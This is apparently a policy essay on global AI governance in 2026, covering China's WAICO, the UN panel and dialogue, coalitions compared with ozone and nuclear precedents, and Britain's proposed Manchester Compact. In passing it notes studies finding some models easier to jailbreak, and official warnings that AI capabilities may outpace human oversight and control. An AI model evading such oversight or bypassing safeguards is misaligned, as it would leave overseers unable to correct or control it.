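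The value of a vote also depends on the decisions it covers. WAICO's members can vote on training programmes, joint research, shared standards and ways of matching countries that need AI services with those that supply them. Its listed functions do not include inspecting laboratories or delaying a model. Lesotho, for example, can vote in WAICO, but the Chinese developer Moonshot AI will still answer to the Chinese government. China also proposed the organisation, hosts it in Shanghai and has most of the technology the other members want, so few of them are likely to vote against China.

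Ethiopia, one of the 118 countries in the UN's count, joined WAICO on the first day. According to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026), Ethiopia's technology ministry linked membership to the country's commitment to AI, digital transformation and international cooperation. The ministry also praised WAICO's aim of making AI beneficial, safe and fair, but Ethiopia appears to want technology more than it wants control over other countries' technology.

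#### A second supplier

WAICO may help its members most by giving them an alternative to the United States. Kazakhstan, for example, signed the American-led Pax Silica declaration in June and WAICO's agreement in July. A government that can turn to either side can ask both for better terms, at least until one demands that it choose.

Many Chinese companies also publish their models' weights, which anyone can download and run. A Tanzanian university that has installed such a model on its own computers can keep using it even if Washington or Beijing orders access cut off. The university is still not fully independent, because it needs chips and the next version of the model may not be free. Alicia García Herrero, an economist who also contributed to the CEIAS discussion, notes that giving models away has kept profits low even for companies with excellent technology. It is unclear how long they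 can afford to do this.

Open models also make dangerous AI harder to control, since a criminal can download the same weights as a university. Blablová cites studies which found that some leading Chinese models are easier to jailbreak, or trick into bypassing their safeguards, than comparable Western ones. She thinks WAICO could make AI safer if it encouraged stricter testing, but so far she sees it mostly as a way to group projects that China already runs with individual countries.

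Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for free expression, expects China to use WAICO's training and standards to make state control of information seem normal. WAICO's members include Belarus, Iran and Myanmar, where AI could strengthen the government while making citizens less free. Those governments' membership does not give their citizens a say in WAICO.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

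The UN's experts proposed several new bodies in 2024, and the General Assembly created two of them in 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 people from all five UN regions, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to companies, researchers and civil society as well as governments.

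The panel presented its first report at the Dialogue's opening session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It found that the length of the software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling those agents lagged behind. The chairs made no policy recommendations because they feared these would politicise the evidence. The General Assembly had asked for reports relevant to policy that did not prescribe it.

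A country with no testing institute can now strengthen its arguments by citing the panel's assessment, which neither Washington nor a company wrote. But the panel's task is to bring together existing research, and it has no right to examine unreleased models. It will therefore tend to learn about a new danger after the developer does, and perhaps after the developer's government does.

The Dialogue gives every country an equal seat but no power over developers. A White House adviser represented the United States in Geneva and stressed adoption and economic growth. In a later discussion among specialists, summarised by Tanner and colleagues, several thought that governments of poorer countries had gained their first real chance to shape the subject, while others found the session too abstract.

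The Dialogue's next session will be in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and its chairs are supposed to work towards common understandings on priorities. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, describes how including everyone gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but makes it hard for members to agree on more than the lowest common denominator. The protection of children was one of the more promising subjects in Geneva.

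The UN's experts recommended two meetings a year, but the General Assembly has so far authorised only the New York session. The panel has a three-year mandate, but if governments let the Dialogue lapse after May, the panel will lose the forum where all of them discuss its findings.

### Coalitions of middle powers

Some governments hope that working together will help them avoid depending on either Washington or Beijing. In a speech at Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged middle powers to cooperate so that the great powers would not dictate terms to them. "Middle powers" usually refers to countries such as Canada, France, Japan, South Korea, India and Brazil, which have considerable wealth or influence but cannot match the United States or China.

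Trade negotiations offer an encouraging precedent. In 1986 Australia and 13 other farm exporters formed the Cairns Group to press the United States and the European Community to open their agricultural markets. At a meeting in Montreal two years later, the group's Latin American members refused to approve progress on other subjects until those two dealt with farming. They could do this because the negotiations required consensus, so even a country as small as Uruguay could hold up the whole package.

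Excluded countries cannot block the United States and China on AI by withholding consent. The two can hold talks without the agreement of Canada or Brazil, and an American company can finish training a model over their objections. Middle powers need something else to withhold. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea supply chipmaking machines and memory, but they depend on American protection, which makes a threat to cut off those supplies hard to carry out. The EU and India have large markets. If they refused to admit models that had failed a common test, developers would lose revenue, and smaller countries could recognise the same test without building their own testing institutes.

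France, Canada and four other governments took a modest step in this direction when they signed the Paris declaration of November 2026. The declaration lets them help design the tests, which gives them more influence than a seat alone would. They would gain much more power if they closed their markets to developers who refused to submit a model for testing.

Most of the 118 countries in the UN's count would remain outside such a coalition. Of the six governments that signed in Paris, only Bahrain was one of the 118. A third group of well-equipped states might restrain the first two, but Malawi could see it as another exclusive group asking it to sign an agreement that others had already written.

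Poorer countries have begun to pool resources. Rwanda leads a Commonwealth consortium on AI whose partners include Bangladesh, Fiji and Togo, and the Kigali declaration came with a proposal for a $60 billion African AI fund. If the money is raised, African governments could share ownership of some of the computers their hospitals and universities rely on, and nobody abroad could cut off a downloaded model running on them. These governments would still depend on foreign suppliers for new chips and have no say over what the leading laboratories build next, but they could refuse a bad offer more easily.

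## How earlier closed groups opened up, and whether AI coalitions are doing so

The Financial Action Task Force began in 1989 with 16 members, and more than 200 countries and territories have since promised to follow its rules against money laundering. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer began with two dozen countries and now covers every country. Both sets of rules now reach about the same number of places, but newcomers received very different amounts of power. Vanuatu, a Pacific state of about 330,000 people, can vote on the ozone rules but not on the money-laundering rules, even though the task force put it on a public list of problem countries in 2016.

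### Four precedents

| | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Financial Action Task Force | Montreal Protocol | Non-Proliferation Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 7 exporters, 1975 | The G7, the European Commission and 8 other countries, 1989 | 24 countries and the European Community, 1987 | Mainly the US and the Soviet Union, 1968 |
| Pressure on outsiders | No sales without inspections | Public lists that make banks wary | A ban on trade in the chemicals | Pressure from allies and, from 1992, the suppliers' export rules |
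| Inducement to join | A part in writing the rules | A way off the list | A fund and a ten-year delay for poorer countries | Peaceful nuclear technology, and neighbours without bombs |
| Say for latecomers | A veto, once admitted | A full say for members, very little for the rest | Half of the power over the fund and over faster cuts | A voice at conferences, but nuclear states can block amendments |
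| Result | 48 governments | 40 members by 2025, with over 200 jurisdictions following the rules | 198 parties, and about 99% of the chemicals gone | About 190 parties, and nine states with nuclear weapons |

#### The suppliers and their customers

In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The next year, seven exporters, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London to agree on what they would sell and on what conditions. They did not publish their guidelines until 1978. Buyers objected that the Non-Proliferation Treaty had promised its members "the fullest possible exchange" of peaceful nuclear technology, and that a group they could not join was now rationing it.

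Some buyers reacted by becoming suppliers. Argentina secretly built a uranium enrichment plant and announced it in 1983, and Brazil also learned to enrich uranium. The group admitted both in the 1990s. It decides by consensus, so each gained a veto. When the group tightened its rules on enrichment technology in 2011, the two countries won wording that accepted their joint inspection agency in place of a stricter inspection agreement that neither had signed.

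Most countries that only buy nuclear technology are still outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group. India, whose nuclear test prompted the group's first meetings, received an exemption from its main export condition in 2008 and applied to join in 2016. China blocked the application, as any member can.

#### The money-laundering lists

In 2000 and 2001 the Financial Action Task Force named 23 countries and territories as uncooperative under rules they had not written. It rarely had to ask for sanctions, because banks charge listed countries more or stop dealing with them. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that capital flowing into a country falls by an average of 7.6 per cent of its GDP when it goes on the grey list, the milder of the two lists now in use.

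Listed countries usually changed their laws, and all 23 were off the list by 2006. A few large ones also became members, including Russia, which was on the first list in 2000 and joined in 2003. Smaller countries belong to nine regional bodies, which can send delegations to the task force's meetings but do not take part in its decisions. In 2025 South Africa was still the only African country with full membership.

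Members can go on the grey list too, as South Africa did in 2023. But listing has been stricter for some countries than for others. In 2016 assessors rated the United States non-compliant with the rule on identifying a company's real owners, yet it stayed off the list.

#### The ozone fund

The ozone treaty's trade ban put more pressure on small importers than on China and India, which could make ozone-depleting chemicals themselves. In the 1980s both countries used little of these chemicals, but they expected to build refrigerators for hundreds of millions of people, enough to undo the founders' cuts. Neither joined until after the richer parties agreed in London in 1990 to create a fund to pay poorer countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. The fund started with $160 million for three years, with up to $80 million more if large countries such as China and India joined. China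 joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

The London meeting also changed who decides. Developing countries hold seven of the 14 seats on the committee that runs the fund. If its members cannot agree, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority of both rich and developing countries. The parties need the same double majority when they vote to speed up cuts. Rich countries also had to act first and stopped making most of the main chemicals by 1996, while developing countries had until 2010.

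#### The promise to disarm

The Non-Proliferation Treaty separates the five states that had tested a nuclear bomb before 1967 from everyone else. The others gave up nuclear weapons and accepted inspections. In return they expected help with nuclear energy and a promise to negotiate "in good faith" towards disarmament, which appears in the treaty's sixth article without a deadline.

The five nuclear states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty can point out that the number of warheads worldwide fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 in 2025. Most other members answer that all five still have nuclear weapons and are modernising them. These other members had their best chance to press for disarmament in 1995, when the treaty's initial 25-year term ended. They agreed to extend it indefinitely, partly in return for promises such as a ban on nuclear tests. The United States and China signed the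 test ban a year later but have not ratified it.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is unequal, but it has probably made most of its members safer. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and only nine have them today. So resentment of an unfair agreement is weak evidence that it has failed.

### Sharing power or adding followers

None of these groups' founders gave up control out of generosity alone. The founders of the ozone treaty shared power because they needed China and India, which could have wrecked the treaty by staying out. The founders of the task force needed very little from Vanuatu, while Vanuatu's banks needed access to dollars. Argentina and Brazil got their vetoes after they had learned to make what the suppliers were refusing to sell.

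Membership totals don't show this difference. A better sign is whether a newcomer can change a rule or stop others from changing it, as Argentina and Brazil did in 2011. Dates also matter. The ozone treaty's rich members had to stop production by a set year, and anyone could check whether they had, while the nuclear powers had only a duty to negotiate. A fixed term can also help latecomers, because the founders need their consent again when it expires.

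Speed is a good argument for leaving decisions to a few members. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Financial Action Task Force agreed on new rules against terrorist financing in about seven weeks, which a body of 200 members would have struggled to do. But shared power does not always lead to deadlock. The ozone parties have tightened their schedule several times under the double majority.

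China is the clearest case of a country that could wreck an AI agreement by staying out. Most other countries cannot do so yet. If computing power becomes cheaper and spreads, more of them could host a laboratory that the leading states want to restrain, which would give them the kind of bargaining power that China and India had in 1990. The leading states may prefer to settle the rules before that happens.

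### Why AI is a harder case

The chemicals that damage the ozone layer have not changed since 1987, so the parties to the Montreal Protocol can keep an accurate list by meeting once a year. Frontier AI changes within months, so governments might need to let a small technical committee revise the tests between meetings. That would return much of the power to the few countries with the experts, though a wider membership could still choose the committee and overrule it.

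Breaches of the ozone treaty can also be detected in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising for several years. Researchers later used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese authorities acted. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and compare the result with a country's records. AI is harder to check in these ways, because a forbidden training run leaves no trace in the atmosphere and anyone with a copy of a model can make another.

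The companies that made ozone-damaging chemicals also had less to lose than AI companies do. DuPont, the largest maker, got only about 2 per cent of its revenue from them and expected to sell the replacements. Frontier models are nearly the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic.

A refrigerator works about as well with a different coolant, but nobody has a ready substitute for a more capable general-purpose model. The lack of a substitute matters less to ordinary users than to developers. A hospital that wants help reading X-rays doesn't need a model that can carry out AI research, and can use a narrow system or an older model instead. A company or an army that wants to stay ahead of its rivals would not accept those alternatives. A fund could therefore compensate many countries for restraint, but probably not the United States or China.

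### Endorsing, joining and voting

News reports often say a coalition is growing when a government endorses its text, joins it, or gains a vote in it. Endorsing a text means publicly supporting what others have written. Joining brings whatever duties and benefits come with membership. Having a vote means the group must count the government's opinion before making or changing a rule.

Members of the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group endorse the G7's work and can shape the group's own action plan, but the G7 members keep control of the principles and the code for developers. So far, the Friends Group's growth has only added countries that support the principles and code without controlling them. Russia went from the Financial Action Task Force's blacklist to membership, but Friends Group members have no similar path to a seat among the countries that decide.

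Pax Silica is harder to classify, because its signatories do join a group. They attend its meetings and can hope for better access to American technology. But the declaration has no voting procedure, and each government keeps control of its own export licences. The seven founders had already written the declaration when India and Germany signed it. A signatory can decline to sign the next document, as most did with the San Francisco Declaration, but declining does not stop the others from going ahead.

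Neither group has followed the founding ozone parties, who agreed in London to share with latecomers the decisions they had previously made alone. The G20 starts from a better position because China, India, Brazil and Indonesia are already full members.

### Britain's Manchester Compact

G20 leaders endorsed a set of AI principles in 2019, based on the OECD's. Britain wants a stronger text when it chairs the group in 2027. Andy Burnham first suggested this in September 2026, on the eve of the UN General Assembly, saying that Britain's relations with the United States, China and the EU could make it an "honest broker", according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026).

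On 30 November he gave the proposed agreement its name, the Manchester Compact, and four guardrails, which the Prime Minister's Office published that day:

- Control: AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Openness: developers tell governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent checks: outside experts can examine whether developers are managing those risks.
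- Public benefit: developers build AI for science and medicine and keep it out of the hands of bad actors.

The guardrails have no thresholds or dates yet, so they are closer to the nuclear powers' promise to disarm than to the ozone timetable. Independent checks would be the biggest improvement on the G7's process, in which nobody verifies what companies report. According to Byrne's transcript of the hearing, Burnham told MPs that the experts might even work inside the laboratories. Byrne, one of the MPs questioning him, noted that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report. Burnham replied that people in the industry, including at Anthropic, were worried and had told him that governments needed to intervene.

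The public-benefit guardrail may cause the most trouble with countries outside the G20. Burnham said he wanted to "concentrate these models in the hands of good actors", which requires someone to decide who the good actors are. American officials already make a similar decision, using unpublished criteria, when they help choose trusted partners. If a few governments drew up a list of good actors for the whole world, a power company in Pakistan could be left without a tool that its attackers had stolen.

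#### The warning behind it

Burnham based his appeal on a letter dated 29 November from the directors of the AI Security Institute (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also wrote that current safety techniques have significant limitations, with "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

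Some reports made the letter sound more definite than it was about AI that improves itself without people. The Straits Times attributed to the letter the claim that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months", but in the transcript, Burnham says this in his own words after he has finished quoting. The institute had called the matter highly uncertain. Its warning is still serious because it sees evidence that most governments don't see.

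Burnham also raised a more immediate concern, telling the MPs that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. A cyberattack had just disrupted the country's work and pensions ministry. These attacks strengthen the case for common defences, but they are examples of misuse and provide little evidence about whether people could lose control of a future system.

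#### What Washington wants

The United States chairs the G20 in 2026. Before technology ministers met in North Carolina on 1 September, a White House official said that Washington would press members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, notes that the G20 cannot compel anyone, but governments cite its language when they make rules at home. A statement against international oversight could therefore keep influencing national rules after the US term as chair ends. Canada signalled that it would argue for a balance between innovation and public safety.

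Washington does not object to every kind of oversight. *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) reports that the administration was debating an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the industry body that polices American stockbrokers. According to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), Trump also announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six large American technology companies around the start of October, while rejecting calls to cooperate with China. A week earlier, he and Xi had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI safety.

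At a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen in November, Trump promised to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI, as Castillo and Kurtenbach (2026) report in *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*. Burnham seems to have had this in mind when he told the MPs that "guardrails" was Trump's own phrase. He could also avoid the American objection to new bodies by relying on existing testing institutes, though an agreement on common tests would still need American laboratories to take part.

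#### What Beijing might accept

At the Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Xi asked that AI remain under human control. That is close to the first of Burnham's guardrails, so China could probably sign a general statement on control. A promise to keep models from "bad actors" would be harder, because Xi also told the summit that countries should keep technology development open, and he may see such a promise as another name for export controls. Beijing would find it harder still to accept foreign experts inside Chinese laboratories, as Washington would in American ones.

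Burnham also said that "elected governments serving the public" must shape AI's future. Britain cannot get a G20 agreement on those terms, because China and Saudi Arabia are members. If he wants the countries that could build dangerous systems to promise restraint, he has to deal with their governments, whether or not they were elected.

#### The Miami meeting

G20 leaders will meet on 14 and 15 December 2026 at Trump National Doral, a resort near Miami owned by President Trump's family (Ceballos 2026, *The G20 summit is coming to Miami*). Britain will take over the G20 presidency at the summit. The AI Security Institute has promised to publish details of new international standards beforehand so that governments can discuss them.

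Miami may not be a good place for that discussion. Two delegates told the South China Morning Post in the summer that the United States wanted to narrow the agenda to immigration, transnational crime, terrorism, foreign investment and "fair trade". One of them said the Americans treated the summit as a backdrop for a photograph of Trump and Xi (Patrick 2026, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*). Both spoke anonymously and may have been airing a grievance. AI has become more urgent since then, and local experts whom Ceballos cites think it could be a major topic.

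Britain's timetable is slow even if the discussion goes well. Burnham admitted that the world could not wait until the Manchester summit in November 2027 to act. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) suggests that the date for his safeguards could shift. Willing countries could start using a common incident report or a shared test much earlier, and the leaders could adopt it later.

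### Who the G20 leaves out

The G20 covers far more people than the G7, but 97 of the UN's 193 members have no seat in it, either of their own or through the EU or the African Union. These countries have about 1.7 billion people and include Pakistan, Bangladesh, the Philippines and Vietnam. Singapore is also among them, despite its part in joint testing. Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, which will host the next two AI summits, are too. The G20's host can invite non-members as guests, but they have no right to return the next year.

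Even full members can be left out of a summit. The US invitation list for the G20 summit in Miami omits South Africa and adds Poland, according to The Rio Times' *US Drops South Africa From G20 Invites* (2026). South Africa is a founding member. Daily Maverick's *SA Has Moved On From Trump's G20 Summit Snub* (2026) reports that Trump boycotted the summit South Africa hosted in 2025, then withdrew its invitation to his own. Menéndez's *Cumbre del G20 en Doral* reports that Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, called on Washington to invite South Africa, but it was still off the list on 20 November.

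The change is tiny in population terms, since South Africa has about 65 million people, or 0.8 per cent of the world's total. But without it, Africa has only the African Union's shared seat. South Africa also ran a task force on AI during its G20 presidency, and it will now miss the meeting where Britain hopes to open discussion of new standards.

A party to the Montreal Protocol keeps its vote wherever the parties meet, so no host can exclude it. The G20 has no charter. Its members normally work by consensus, but they can go ahead without a member, as they did in Johannesburg in 2025 when they adopted a declaration despite the American boycott. Adopting a declaration the same way in Manchester would avoid an American veto, but it would leave out the country with most of the world's AI compute.

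Britain has offered other countries the expertise of its AI Security Institute, which gives them a practical reason to take part. It has not proposed a penalty for those that stay out, and could not impose much of one alone. The offer is a little like the ozone fund, except that Britain would control all of it. Countries without such an institute would gain more if they could help choose which dangers Britain's tests for, and if they could join the compact and vote on later changes. G20 members might resist giving them a vote. Britain could still invite them to the preparatory talks, starting with South Africa, whose ambassador to Washington says his country is already talking to London about 2027.
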